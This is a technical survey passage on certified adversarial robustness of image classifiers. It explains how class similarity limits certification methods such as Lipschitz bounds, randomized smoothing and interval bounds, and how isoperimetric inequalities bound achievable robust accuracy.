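Distances between existing images also cannot show whether a perturbation changes the true label. Suppose that the true class is A below zero and B above it, but the data contain only the points −0.5 and 3. With ε = 1, the points are far enough apart for a classifier with its boundary at 1 to have perfect robust accuracy. An attacker can move −0.5 to 0.3, where the true class is B. The classifier still returns A, and a certificate at −0.5 would guarantee this wrong answer. The usual definition of robust accuracy counts it as a success because it compares the prediction with the label of the original input.

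A change of 8 brightness levels out of 255 seldom alters what a photograph shows, so the risk that a perturbation makes the label invalid matters most at larger radii. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.45, an attacker can reduce a black-and-white digit to two nearly identical greys, with brightness 0.45 and 0.55. A person might struggle to read the result, but different digits still give different images, so the lowest possible robust error remains zero. To find the radius at which labels stop being valid, researchers would have to ask people to label the perturbed images.

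## What similar classes cost certified models

The classes in common image datasets are several times farther apart than the usual perturbation radius, yet certified models fall far short of perfect accuracy on them. Part of the shortfall comes from the certification methods, each of which certifies a smaller radius than the distance between classes would allow. This reduction matters most where the classes are close together.

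### How each method loses radius

If a cat image and a dog image lie at ℓ2 distance D and the network has Lipschitz constant L, the difference between the cat and dog scores can change by at most √2·LD between the two images. To classify both correctly, the network needs this difference to be positive at the cat and negative at the dog, so the two score margins add up to at most √2·LD. Dividing the margins by √2·L gives the certified radii, which therefore add up to at most D. No classifier can exceed this total, so Lipschitz certification loses nothing if L is exact and the score difference changes at the maximum rate all the way from one image to the other.

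Neither condition holds in practice. Two images at distance D = 0.6 could each have a certified radius of 0.3. But if the computed L is three times the true value, their radii average at most 0.1, which is below the common test radius of 0.141. With the same error, the radii of two images at distance 6 could still average as much as 1.

Randomized smoothing blurs small differences between images because the noisy copies of close images overlap. If an image of class B lies halfway between two images of class A, at distance D from each, a classifier can be robust at all three for any radius below D/2. The second column of the table gives the largest radius that smoothing can certify at all three, with the best possible base classifier and exact vote shares. The third column gives the corresponding radius when class A occupies a whole sphere of radius D around the class B image, in 3,072 dimensions.

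| Noise σ | Class A on two sides | Class A on all sides |
|---|---|---|
| D/4 | 0.46D | 0.026D |
| D/2 | 0.39D | 0.013D |
| D | 0.25D | 0.006D |

The values in the third column are so low because noise in 3,072 dimensions has a length of about 55σ and is nearly perpendicular to any given direction. With σ = D, noisy copies of the central image lie on average 55.42σ from the centre, and noisy copies of an image on the sphere lie on average 55.43σ from the centre. Both distances vary by about 0.7σ from copy to copy, so the base classifier can hardly tell the two groups apart. Reducing σ to D/20 raises the certified radius to about 0.12D. At smaller σ, the radius is limited because a vote among 1,000 copies cannot certify more than about 2.5σ. Real images are unlikely to have another class on every side, so the third column is an extreme case.

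With bound propagation, the loss comes from loose bounds. When two classes are close, the extra outputs that these bounds allow can include the wrong prediction.

### Three points on a line

*Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) cites a proof by Mirman and colleagues that interval bound propagation cannot certify every point in a certain three-point dataset at the largest radius that the points' separation allows. For example, let the points −2 and 2 on a line belong to class A and 0 to class B. A classifier with boundaries at −1 and 1 is robust at all three points for every ε below 1, but there is no single ReLU network that interval bounds can certify at all three points for every such ε.

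Suppose they could. Let g be the score of B minus the score of A. Because the outer points are robust at every radius below 1, g cannot be positive at −1 or 1. The lower interval bound on g around 0 is positive for every ε below 1, so it must fall to zero as ε reaches 1, and g must equal this bound at both −1 and 1. An interval bound adds up the worst case of each hidden unit separately, so it can be exact at both points only if every unit that contributes to the fall reaches its worst value at both. The same holds for every earlier layer. But a unit in the first layer computes a straight line before its ReLU, and a sloping line reaches its worst value at only one end of the interval, so the bound cannot be exact at both.

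For any one radius ε below 1, a suitable network exists. It needs two hidden units, which apply a ReLU to k(x − ε) and k(−x − ε), with k = 1/(2 − 2ε). The network predicts B if their sum is below one half. Both units are zero everywhere within ε of 0, and one of them is at least 1 everywhere within ε of an outer point, so interval bounds certify all three points. The slope k is 5 at ε = 0.9 and 50 at ε = 0.99. Interval bounds thus fail only at the limit, but the network must become steeper as the perturbed regions approach each other.

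ℓ∞-distance networks avoid this problem. Each neuron outputs the ℓ∞ distance between its input and a stored vector, plus an offset. This output cannot change by more than the input does, so the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in ℓ∞ distance. A perturbation of size ε therefore moves each score by at most ε, so the prediction is certified if the margin between the top two scores exceeds 2ε.

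Zhang, Jiang and colleagues prove that if the classes in a dataset are more than 2r apart, such a network can certify every example at radius r. The first layer has one neuron for each example, which computes the distance from the input to that example. The second layer gives each class a score equal to the negative of the distance from the input to the nearest example of that class. At any example, the correct class scores 0 and every other class scores below −2r, so the margin is more than 2r, which is enough to certify radius r. For the three points, the scores at 0 are 0 for B and −2 for A, and the same network is certified at every radius below 1.

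The construction stores the entire dataset, which takes 50,000 neurons for CIFAR-10. It is only a nearest-neighbour classifier on new images, but it shows that the certification method does not prevent perfect certified accuracy on the training set.

Training fell far short of this. When Zhang, Jiang and colleagues trained such a network on CIFAR-10 with an earlier recipe, only 1.62% of the training images reached the target margin. The target was high, at ten times the perturbation radius, but lowering it made the results worse. They traced the problem to a technique that smooths training by starting the neurons with a gentler measure of distance. This raises the Lipschitz constant of a six-layer network to several hundred. A new loss function that accounts for this raised certified accuracy at a radius of 8/255 from 33.30% to 40.06%.

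### Moving two spheres closer together

In *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023), De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues measured how the distance between classes affects training against outer bounds. Their two classes were concentric spheres in ten dimensions, so the margin between them was the difference between their radii. They drew 500 training points and 10,000 test points and trained networks with one hidden layer of 100 neurons.

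Some of the networks used adversarial training, and the others used Wong and Kolter's method, which minimizes an upper bound on the loss under attack. The method computes this bound with a convex relaxation, which replaces the set of values a ReLU can produce with a larger set that is easier to optimize over. The ℓ2 perturbation radius was 4.0 throughout.

As the spheres moved closer together, certified training fell further behind adversarial training. The gap reached 30 percentage points in ordinary error and 35 in robust error. De Bartolomeis and colleagues measured robust error with a strong attack rather than with certificates. The gap therefore arose because the networks trained for certification were easier to attack, not because robustness is difficult to prove.

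Their explanation involves unstable ReLU neurons, whose incoming value is positive under some allowed perturbations of an input and negative under others. If the incoming value keeps the same sign, the relaxation is exact. If it can range from −1 to 1, the relaxation allows an output of 0.5 when the incoming value is 0, although the true output is 0. A narrow margin between classes requires a boundary made of more straight pieces, and the training points lie closer to it. Both tend to make more neurons unstable. The number of unstable neurons rose as the margin shrank, but the experiment could not change this number on its own to test whether it causes the gap.

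De Bartolomeis and colleagues raised the perturbation radius on CIFAR-10, which made the fixed distances between classes smaller relative to the radius. At an ℓ2 radius of 9/255, the same two training methods gave robust errors of 21.7% (adversarial training) and 23.3%. These rose to 29.8% and 44.7% at 36/255, and to 38.6% and 63.0% at 72/255.

Certified training is not always at a disadvantage when the radius is large relative to the distance between classes. On MNIST under ℓ∞ attack at a radius of 0.3, a network trained on interval bounds had a robust error of 5.8%, compared with 9.5% after adversarial training. At 0.4, the errors were 10.4% and 32.1%. The shape of the perturbations and the kind of images also matter.

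### Adding similar classes to a classifier

Comparisons between real classes usually change the number of classes and the images along with the similarity. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) kept the number of classes fixed when comparing similar with dissimilar ones. They started from RIVAL-10, a dataset with the ten classes of CIFAR-10, larger images and labels for 18 visual attributes, and added 5 or 10 ImageNet classes that were either similar or dissimilar to the original ten. They used a language model to choose the classes and measured similarity by the distances between classes in an image network's features. "Similar" here refers to meaning and learned features, not pixel distance.

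The test images came from a generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers, called the latent code, into a picture. Zhang, Hu and colleagues either changed the latent code by a given ℓ2 distance or switched attributes of the picture on and off inside the generator, rather than perturbing pixels directly. The table shows how often these random changes altered the prediction of a DenseNet-161, a standard image classifier.

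| Change | Original 10 classes | 10 dissimilar classes added | 10 similar classes added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent code, 0.1 | 0.00% | 0.10% | 3.39% |
| Latent code, 0.3 | 0.09% | 0.12% | 6.68% |
| Latent code, 0.8 | 0.16% | 0.29% | 8.51% |
| 1 attribute | 0.02% | 0.15% | 5.50% |
| 5 attributes | 0.60% | 5.31% | 9.53% |
| 7 attributes | 2.20% | 14.50% | 10.08% |
| 10 attributes | 7.06% | 35.51% | 14.14% |

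Doubling the number of classes had almost no effect under small changes if the new classes were dissimilar, but a large effect if they were similar. Both classifiers have 20 classes, so the number of classes cannot explain the difference.

The order reverses when 7 or more attributes change. Switching 10 of 18 attributes can turn a picture into one of something else, and a new prediction may then be right. Using a larger set of 27 attributes reduced the figure from 35.51% to 14.24%. But 10 of 27 attributes is about the same share as 7 of 18, for which the figure was 14.50%, so the larger set may have helped only because 10 attributes are a smaller share of it.

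To compute certificates, Zhang, Hu and colleagues applied randomized smoothing to the latent code and to the attributes. In the attribute version, noise flips each attribute with probability ρ, and the certified radius is the number of flips that provably cannot change the vote. The next table gives their results for an ordinary ResNet-50. Accuracy is the share of images for which the vote agrees with the prediction on the unperturbed image, and the radius is averaged over only those images.

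| Added classes | Accuracy, ρ = 0.10 | Certified flips, ρ = 0.10 | Certified flips, ρ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 dissimilar | 100.0% | 0.95 | 2.83 |
| 5 similar | 88.3% | 0.93 | 2.48 |
| 10 dissimilar | 99.8% | 0.96 | 1.53 |
| 10 similar | 89.6% | 0.83 | 2.60 |

At ρ = 0.10, class similarity reduces accuracy by about a tenth and the average radius only slightly. The average radius understates the loss because it excludes images that the vote misclassifies. If those images count as zero, the average for 20 classes is 0.96 when the added classes are dissimilar and 0.74 when they are similar. At ρ = 0.20, the 10 dissimilar classes have the smaller radius, which is consistent with their instability when many attributes change.

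With only the original ten classes, the certified radius at ρ = 0.10 was 1.83 flips, almost twice the highest value in the table for the same ρ. The drop with more classes comes largely from the sampling. The procedure divides its allowance for error among all classes, so each class gets less when there are more of them. With 1,000 noisy copies, even a unanimous vote can certify two flips for 10 classes but only one for 15 or 20.

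Smoothing the latent code produced smaller differences. With σ = 0.30, the DenseNet's average certified radius was 0.742 for the original classes, 0.726 with 10 dissimilar classes added and 0.704 with 10 similar ones added. The sampling limit for 20 classes is about 0.743, so most votes in both 20-class versions must have been close to unanimous.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also tested classifiers that first predict the attributes and then derive the class from them, and found that this does not reliably make up for the effect of similar classes. With similar classes added, it raised the ResNet's accuracy at ρ = 0.10 by about three points. But the attribute-based DenseNet changed its prediction more often than the ordinary one, at 11.51% compared with 8.51% for the largest latent change.

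The experiment is good evidence that similarity itself makes predictions less stable. It is weaker evidence of the size of the effect on ordinary certified accuracy, because the images were generated, the reference labels were the models' own predictions, and the certificates do not cover arbitrary pixel changes.

### From ten classes to a thousand

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes a family of networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 that can grow to two billion parameters. The table shows the certified accuracy on pixels of a version with 256 million parameters. It was tested on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size in 100 classes, and on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 64 by 64 pixel images in 200 classes. The radii are ℓ2 distances.

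| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 10 | 100 | 200 |
| Training images per class | 5,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Ordinary accuracy | 85.0% | 57.4% | 45.5% |
| Certified at 36/255 | 73.2% | 44.1% | 35.0% |
| Certified at 72/255 | 58.8% | 31.9% | 25.9% |
| Certified at 108/255 | 43.3% | 22.2% | 18.0% |

Most of the decline in certified accuracy comes from lower ordinary accuracy. Of the images the network classifies correctly, 86% have a certificate at 36/255 on CIFAR-10, compared with 77% on each of the other two datasets. This share reflects how far correctly classified images lie from the decision boundary, so it is the better measure of how much accuracy is lost by requiring a certificate.

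CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10, a tenth as many images of each, and several groups of closely related classes. Some of the difference in results must come from the shortage of images, because certified accuracy on both datasets rose when Hu and colleagues added generated training images.

Tiny-ImageNet has twice as many classes as CIFAR-100 and the same number of images per class, yet the share of correctly classified images that were certified was no lower. But Tiny-ImageNet's larger images make certification easier in one respect, because doubling an image's width and height roughly doubles its ℓ2 distance from other images. A radius of 36/255 is therefore only about half as large relative to those distances.

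Hu and colleagues trained a network with one billion parameters on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and a network of the same design on 400 of those classes chosen at random. Image size and the number of images per class were nearly the same for both. At an ℓ2 radius of 1, certified accuracy was 21.1% with 1,000 classes and 30.0% with 400. Ordinary accuracy was 40.2% and 51.7%, so 52% and 58% of the correctly classified images were certified. Differences in training settings may account for some of these gaps.

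Even here, the number of classes is not fully separate from their similarity, because a class is more likely to have a close neighbour when there are more classes. When 400 classes are chosen at random, each has only a 40% chance of keeping its closest neighbour.

A cleaner test would train two networks on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes come in 20 groups of five related classes. One network would learn to sort images into these groups, and the other into 20 random groups of five classes. The two tasks would have the same images, number of groups and number of examples per group, and would differ only in how similar the groups are to each other.

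### Asking for less between similar classes

Papers from 2020 and 2021 dealt with similar classes by relaxing the robustness guarantee. *Adaptive Verifiable Training Using Pairwise Class Similarity* (Wang, Eykholt and colleagues, 2020) started with a small network trained on CIFAR-10 to be certifiably robust at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The network misclassified 57% of the unperturbed test images, compared with about 22% after ordinary training, and 30% of the images were both correctly classified and certified. It labelled 33.5% of dogs as cats but only 7.5% as cars.

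Wang and colleagues therefore required a smaller radius between similar classes than between dissimilar ones. To find the similar classes, they compared each class's last-layer weights in an ordinary trained network and repeatedly merged the closest classes into groups. Their training loss is the sum of a penalty for possible confusion with classes outside the group at a large radius and a penalty for possible confusion within the group at a small radius. This takes no more computation than ordinary certified training, which already has to compute the bounds on the scores.

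Their second method is a coarse-to-fine classifier, a tree of separate networks. For CIFAR-10, the first network separates animals from vehicles. If it classifies an image as a vehicle, the next network separates aircraft and ships from cars and trucks, and a third identifies the final class. Networks near the top separate dissimilar groups, so they can use a larger radius than those near the bottom.

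The two methods reduced error on unperturbed images by up to 30.89% on CIFAR-10, 26.32% on CIFAR-100 and 9.63% on Fashion-MNIST. Wang and colleagues report that robustness between dissimilar groups did not fall. These gains are relative to a weak baseline. The ℓ∞-distance network of 2021 already certified 40% of CIFAR-10 images at the same radius without relaxing the requirement, so the 2020 figures are a poor guide to how much the approach would improve a current model.

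The drawback of a tree is a weaker guarantee for the exact label, which holds only up to the smallest certified radius on the path from the top to the final class. A picture of a truck might be certified as a vehicle at 8/255 but as a truck only at 2/255. Later networks also cannot correct a mistake made at the top. A tree that splits ten classes two ways at each step needs nine networks.

In *Relaxing Local Robustness*, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) instead certify a set of labels. Suppose a network scores a picture 2.0 for leopard, 1.9 for jaguar and 0.5 for truck, and no perturbation within the radius can change the difference between any two scores by more than 0.3. An attacker might raise jaguar above leopard, so neither label can be certified alone. But both score at least 1.4 higher than truck, so the set {leopard, jaguar} is certified as the top two.

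Leino and Fredrikson accept a certificate for the top k labels for any k up to a chosen limit K. They allow any k in this range because requiring a certificate for the top two labels in every case would not be a relaxation. With scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.9, the first label is certified but the top two are not, because the second and third could change places. K must be well below the number of classes, since a set that contains every label is certified for any input and gives the user no information.

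A second version accepts only sets that fit within groups chosen in advance, such as the 20 groups of CIFAR-100, so it does not certify an unhelpful mixture like leopard and truck. Both versions need only one pass through the network and the Lipschitz constants of the score differences. Leino and Fredrikson report that networks trained this way reject fewer inputs and have higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and a collection of satellite images. These accuracies are not comparable with those for LipNeXt, which count only certificates that cover a single label.

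### When a weaker guarantee is enough

A certificate for a group of labels is enough if the user would act the same way on every label in the group. A camera that opens a gate for vehicles does not need to distinguish cars from trucks. A group certificate can also be enough if the exact label is arbitrary. Some satellite images show both a highway and a pasture, and Leino and Fredrikson point out that a classifier has no reason to separate those labels on such an image.

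Similarity is no reason to relax the requirement if the labels in a group require different actions. Wang and colleagues argue that confusing similar classes usually does less harm, using traffic signs as an example. A car that mistakes a limit of 40 for one of 30 merely changes its speed, whereas a car that mistakes a speed limit for a stop sign brakes suddenly. But signs for 30 and 80 also look alike, and confusing those is dangerous. In medicine, a harmless mole and a melanoma can look similar and require opposite decisions. The user should therefore group classes by the consequences of a mistake, not by the distance between them. If two similar classes must be kept apart, it is safer to keep the full requirement and refer uncertified images to a person.

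## The isoperimetric argument for adversarial examples

The ball has the smallest surface area of all solid shapes with a given volume, which is the answer to the classical isoperimetric problem. A ball of one cubic metre has a surface area of 4.84 square metres, while a cube of the same volume has 6. An even coating therefore also adds the least volume to the ball. A coating one centimetre thick adds 4.9% to the volume of this ball and 6.1% to that of the cube.

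An isoperimetric inequality gives the least that a set of a given size can grow when we add all points within a distance ε of it. If the set consists of the inputs a classifier gets wrong, the enlarged set consists of the inputs that are already wrong or that an attacker can make wrong with a change of at most ε. The inequality therefore turns any classifier's ordinary error rate into a lower bound on its robust error. This also limits certified robust accuracy, which can be no higher than robust accuracy.

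In high dimensions, expanding a set by even a small distance can greatly increase its volume. This is true even of a ball, whose volume grows the least of any set with the same starting volume. Increasing a ball's radius by 1% adds about 3% to its volume in three dimensions, but multiplies its volume by about 19 trillion in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image.

### The inequality for bell curves

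Real inputs do not fill space evenly, so the size of an error set should be its probability and not its volume. The simplest case is a bell curve with standard deviation σ in every direction. If errors have probability α, the share of inputs within an ℓ2 distance ε of an error is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/σ).

Sudakov and Tsirelson proved this Gaussian isoperimetric inequality in 1974, and Borell in 1975. Equality holds when the error set is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose the errors are all inputs whose first coordinate exceeds the centre's by more than t. Their probability is Φ(−t/σ), so t = −σΦ⁻¹(α). An input is within ε of an error if its first coordinate exceeds the centre's by more than t − ε, which has probability Φ(−(t − ε)/σ). Substituting for t gives the formula. The difficult part of the proof is showing that, for any other set of the same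 probability, the probability of being within ε of the set is at least as large.

If the error rate α is 1%, at least 9.2% of inputs lie within σ of an error, and at least half lie within 2.33σ. More inputs lie close to an error when the boundary is round than when it is flat. For example, if the errors are the 1% of inputs farthest from the centre in 3,072 dimensions, about 18% of inputs lie within σ of an error, and half lie within about 1.65σ.

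The next table gives the least possible share of inputs near an error for three ordinary error rates.

| Ordinary error | Within σ | Within 2σ | Within 3σ | Within 5σ | Half of inputs lie within |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2% | 37% | 75% | 99.6% | 2.33σ |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 14% | 46% | 97% | 3.09σ |
| 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.3% | 4% | 60% | 4.75σ |

Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a million only about doubles the distance in the last column. For this kind of data, higher accuracy therefore increases robustness slowly, even if the remaining errors are in the best possible place.

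The number of dimensions, d, determines whether a perturbation of 2.33σ is small, even though d does not appear in the formula. A typical input lies about σ√d from the centre. In three dimensions that distance is about 1.7σ, so the perturbation is larger than the distance. In 3,072 dimensions the distance is about 55σ, and the perturbation is only 4% of it.

This is an example of concentration of measure, the property that nearly all probability lies close to any set of substantial probability. If a set contains half of the inputs, 99.9% of all inputs lie within 3σ of it, whatever its shape. More generally, *The Price of Robustness* (2026), a paper on how many parameters a robust classifier needs, states that the share of inputs farther than ε from such a set shrinks on the order of exp(−dε²), where distances are relative to the typical length of an input. Isoperimetric inequalities are one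 of several ways to prove concentration.

### Classifiers that already make errors

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, applied the argument to two classes of inputs spread evenly over concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in d = 500 dimensions. Of all sets of a given size on a sphere, the slowest-growing is a cap, the piece that a flat cut removes. So if a classifier errs on a share α of the inner sphere, the average distance from an input to the nearest error is at most about −Φ⁻¹(α)/√d, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. At a 1% error rate, this is 0.10. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart.

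They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points. It made no errors on 20 million test points, but an attack that moved points only along their own sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 on the inner sphere. This is consistent with the theorem, which allows an average distance of up to about 0.23 at an error rate of one in ten million. They also trained 60 networks of three designs on training sets of different sizes. Whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance to an error was close to the largest value the theorem allows.

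A perfect classifier for this task places its boundary halfway between the spheres and is robust at every radius below 0.15. One of the three designs, a network with quadratic units, can represent boundaries of this kind exactly. With unlimited training data, it learned a boundary that made no errors, so it had no adversarial examples on the spheres. When it was trained on a million points instead, 325 of the 500 numbers that define its boundary were outside the range needed for perfect accuracy. Adversarial examples then existed, although the estimated error rate was only about 10⁻²⁰. The theorem therefore does not show that robustness is impossible here, and the failure comes from learning from a limited sample.

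Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the argument to every distribution with concentration of measure. They assume that for any set with at least half of the probability, all but a small share c of inputs lie within a distance b of the set. If a classifier's error rate exceeds c, the inputs within b of an error must make up more than half of the distribution. Otherwise the remaining inputs would have at least half of the probability, and all but a share c of inputs would lie within b of them. That is impossible, because the errors are all farther away than b and make up more than a share c. The assumption therefore also applies to the set of inputs within b of an error, so all but a share c of inputs lie within 2b of an error, and perturbations of length at most 2b can make the classifier misclassify them.

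This argument does not need to identify the slowest-growing set, so it covers many more distributions, though with weaker constants. For example, it covers strings of n independent entries, where distance is the number of entries that differ. An attacker then needs to change only on the order of √n entries to cause an error. If images consisted of 784 independent pixels, each black or white with equal probability, and a classifier had an error rate of 1%, half of all images would be within about 33 pixel changes of an error. The pixels of a photograph are far from independent, so this result does not carry over directly.

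*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) applies the inequality to real images without assuming anything about how photographs are distributed. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to a fixed photograph, so the noisy copies follow a Gaussian distribution by construction. If a classifier errs on a share μ of these copies, at least half of them lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, that distance is 0.23, while a typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image lies 5.54 from the original.

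For each test image, Ford and colleagues attacked 1,000 noisy copies, measured the median distance to an error, and compared it with this limit. The median was close to the limit for all five CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks they tested. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training improved robustness on the noisy copies mainly by reducing the error rate in noise.

The theorem does not apply to the unperturbed photograph at the centre. If the errors were the 1% of noisy copies farthest from the photograph, half of the copies would lie within 1.65σ of an error, but the photograph itself would be about 57σ from the nearest one. Whether there are errors near the photograph therefore has to be tested by experiment. Ford and colleagues found that on most test images, the distance to the nearest error they could find was close to the value for a flat boundary. The adversarially trained network departed most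 from this pattern, and its errors were farther away than they would be with a flat boundary.

Individual images can differ more from the flat-boundary estimate. An ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. If the boundary were flat, the nearest image with that label would be at a distance of 0.246, but an attack found one at 0.189. An attack that allowed any wrong label found an error at only 0.024.

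### Classifiers without errors

The other main group of theorems concerns changes of prediction and does not require any existing error. Almost any classifier that uses several labels must change its prediction somewhere. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) separates the two groups by how they define an adversarial example. The first group requires the classifier to be wrong about the perturbed input, while the second only requires it to label the perturbed input differently from the original.

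The definitions agree when perturbations are too small to change the true class. They disagree for a perfect classifier whose classes meet at 0.5 on a line. If an attacker moves an input from 0.45 to 0.55, the classifier correctly reports the new class, but its prediction has changed. Robust accuracy counts this as a failure because it compares the prediction with the original label. If most inputs lie this close to another class, no robust classifier exists.

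*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that a smooth generator produces the images from random latent codes. The codes follow a standard normal distribution, so the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies to them. Suppose a classifier divides the generated images into ten equally common classes, so that the codes of each class have probability 0.1. By the inequality, the probability that a random code belongs to a given class and is farther than r from every other class is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.1) − r). At r = 1 this is 1.1%, so over all ten classes, at most about 11% of codes are farther than 1 from the nearest code of a different class.

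At least 89% of the images can therefore change class after a step of length 1 in the latent code. This step is small, since a typical code with 100 latent numbers has length 10. If the generator stretches distances by at most a factor K, the image changes by at most K. The bound is strict if the generator is smooth, but weak if small changes in the code can produce very different images. Fawzi and colleagues also proved that some perturbations work against several classifiers at once if they all have low error rates.

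Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, placed no generator between the bell curve and the image. They assume that images lie in the unit cube, with every pixel value between 0 and 1, and that the classifier assigns at most half of the cube to the class in question. With three or more labels, at most one class can fail to meet this condition. Let U be the peak density of the class, compared with a density of 1 for inputs spread evenly over the whole cube. A random image from the class is then either misclassified or within an ℓ2 distance ε of a different prediction with a probability of at least

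1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

The proof maps a Gaussian distribution onto the cube by applying Φ to each coordinate. The slope of Φ is at most 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, so the map shrinks distances to at most that fraction of their original length. A perturbation of size ε in the cube therefore reaches at least as much as one of size √(2π)·ε in the Gaussian space. If the other labels occupy at least half of the cube, then by the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, at most 1 − Φ(√(2π)·ε) of the cube's volume lies farther than ε from them. By a standard Gaussian tail bound, this volume is at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε), and the class's probability of falling there is at most U times that bound.

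Shafahi and colleagues print the exponent as −2πε², which is wrong and results from a misquoted tail estimate. For example, if the other labels occupy the half of a 3,072-dimensional cube where the average pixel value is below 0.5, the volume farther than ε = 2 from that half is about twice what the printed formula allows.

Suppose ten classes each fill a tenth of the cube evenly, so that U = 10. At ε = 1, which is small compared with the cube's diagonal of 55, the corrected bound shows that at least 93% of images are vulnerable. At the common test radius of 0.141, the bound gives no information. A sharper version uses the fact that the classifier assigns only a tenth of the cube to each class. It replaces the leftover volume with 1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) + √(2π)·ε) and shows that at least 49% of images are vulnerable even at 0.141. Some classifier labels these classes perfectly, but none is robust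 on most images at a radius of 0.5 or more.

The conclusion depends heavily on U. If each pixel of a class used only half of its range, the class would occupy at most 1/2³⁰⁷² of the cube's volume, and U would be at least 2³⁰⁷². The bound would then be vacuous at any radius below 26. Papers call such a class "concentrated", meaning that its distribution is localized in a small part of the cube, but this is different from concentration of measure. Whether photographs are localized enough to make the bound vacuous is an empirical question.

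The same bound holds for ℓ∞ distance, but it is much less useful there because every ℓ∞ perturbation of interest is below 1. If a classifier decides by whether one pixel value is above 0.5, the inputs on one side and those within ε of them make up 0.5 + ε of the cube. For ε = 0.1 that is 60%, and the theorem requires at least 59.9%, so a better proof could not raise the bound much. Shafahi and colleagues obtain a stronger result for attacks that may change a few pixel values by any amount. In the example with ten evenly filled classes, changing 107 of the 3,072 pixel values is enough to alter the prediction for at least half of the images.

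A classifier that is allowed to abstain can avoid the limits set by these theorems, because it can leave most of the cube unlabelled. An attacker can still push images into the unlabelled region, which makes the classifier less useful but does not produce a wrong label.

### When spread helps

For two equally common bell curves with centres at a distance m from the midpoint, the lowest possible robust error is Φ(−(m − ε)/σ). This equals Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/σ), where α is the ordinary error Φ(−m/σ). At a fixed ordinary error, a larger σ lowers the robust error. But if σ increases while m stays fixed, the classes overlap more and α rises. The table shows both effects at ε = 1.

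| Distance of centres from midpoint (m) | Spread (σ) | Ordinary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 8 | 4 | 2.3% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 2 | 15.9% | 30.9% |

As the spread grows, robust error falls by about three quarters if the distance between the classes grows with it, but nearly doubles if the class centres stay fixed.

The second row is the first with every coordinate multiplied by four. Dividing ε by four without changing the data would give the same robust error. Rescaling pixel values from 0–1 to 0–255 while keeping ε at 1 has the same effect, but it would not make the classifier more robust in any meaningful sense. Spread matters if, for example, ε is the largest change that people overlook and one collection of images varies more than another on the same scale.

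The direction of the spread also matters. If σ is 1 along the line through the centres and 4 in every other direction, with m = 2, the best boundary is still perpendicular to that line and the robust error remains 15.9%. Variation within a class, such as different backgrounds behind the same animal, gives no protection if it runs parallel to the boundary with the next class.

Shafahi and colleagues conclude that more varied classes are more vulnerable, because a class that spreads over more of the cube has a lower U. This fits the third row of the table. The cube has a fixed size, so classes that fill more of it can move only so far apart. Variety helps only if the distance between classes also increases, or if that distance stays the same and overlap does not increase.

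Shafahi and colleagues also studied higher resolution by enlarging MNIST images, replacing each pixel with a block of b × b identical pixels. They proved that if every classifier on the original images is vulnerable at an ℓ2 radius ε with some probability, every classifier on the enlarged images is vulnerable at bε with at least that probability, and vice versa. One can classify a large image by averaging each block and passing the result to a classifier for small images. Averaging reduces a perturbation of length bε to at most ε. Conversely, one can classify a small image by enlarging it and passing it to a classifier for large images.

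Enlarging images by a factor of b in width and height multiplies the number of dimensions by b², but does not change the limit on robustness relative to the length of the image vectors. In experiments, ordinary networks became more vulnerable on enlarged images. With adversarial training, the perturbation radius that the networks could withstand doubled whenever the image width doubled, as the theorem predicts for the best possible classifier. The additional vulnerability of the ordinary networks therefore came from their training.

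### The same half-space in randomized smoothing

With two classes, randomized smoothing certifies the radius σΦ⁻¹(p1), where p1 is the winner's share of the noisy votes. This radius equals −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where μ = 1 − p1 is the share of votes against the winner. Ford and colleagues showed that at least half of the noisy copies have an error within this same distance. The distance is therefore an upper limit on robustness under the isoperimetric inequality and a guaranteed minimum under the certificate.

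The two results concern different attacks. In the isoperimetric argument, the attacker may choose a separate perturbation for each noisy copy, so the errors gain everything within ε. Against a smoothed classifier, the attacker must choose one perturbation for the original image, and it shifts all noisy copies in the same direction. The number

Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ)

is the least share of copies the attacker can reach with separate perturbations and the greatest share of votes the attacker can gain with a common one.

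For a half-space, the two shares are equal. If all the errors lie to the right of a flat boundary, the best perturbation for every copy is a step straight to the right, so choosing perturbations separately gives no advantage. Compared with a half-space, any other shape lets separate perturbations reach at least as many copies and lets a common shift gain at most as many votes. The proof for the common shift uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about the best test for deciding between two distributions. For two bell curves that differ only by a shift, the best test divides the space with a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift.

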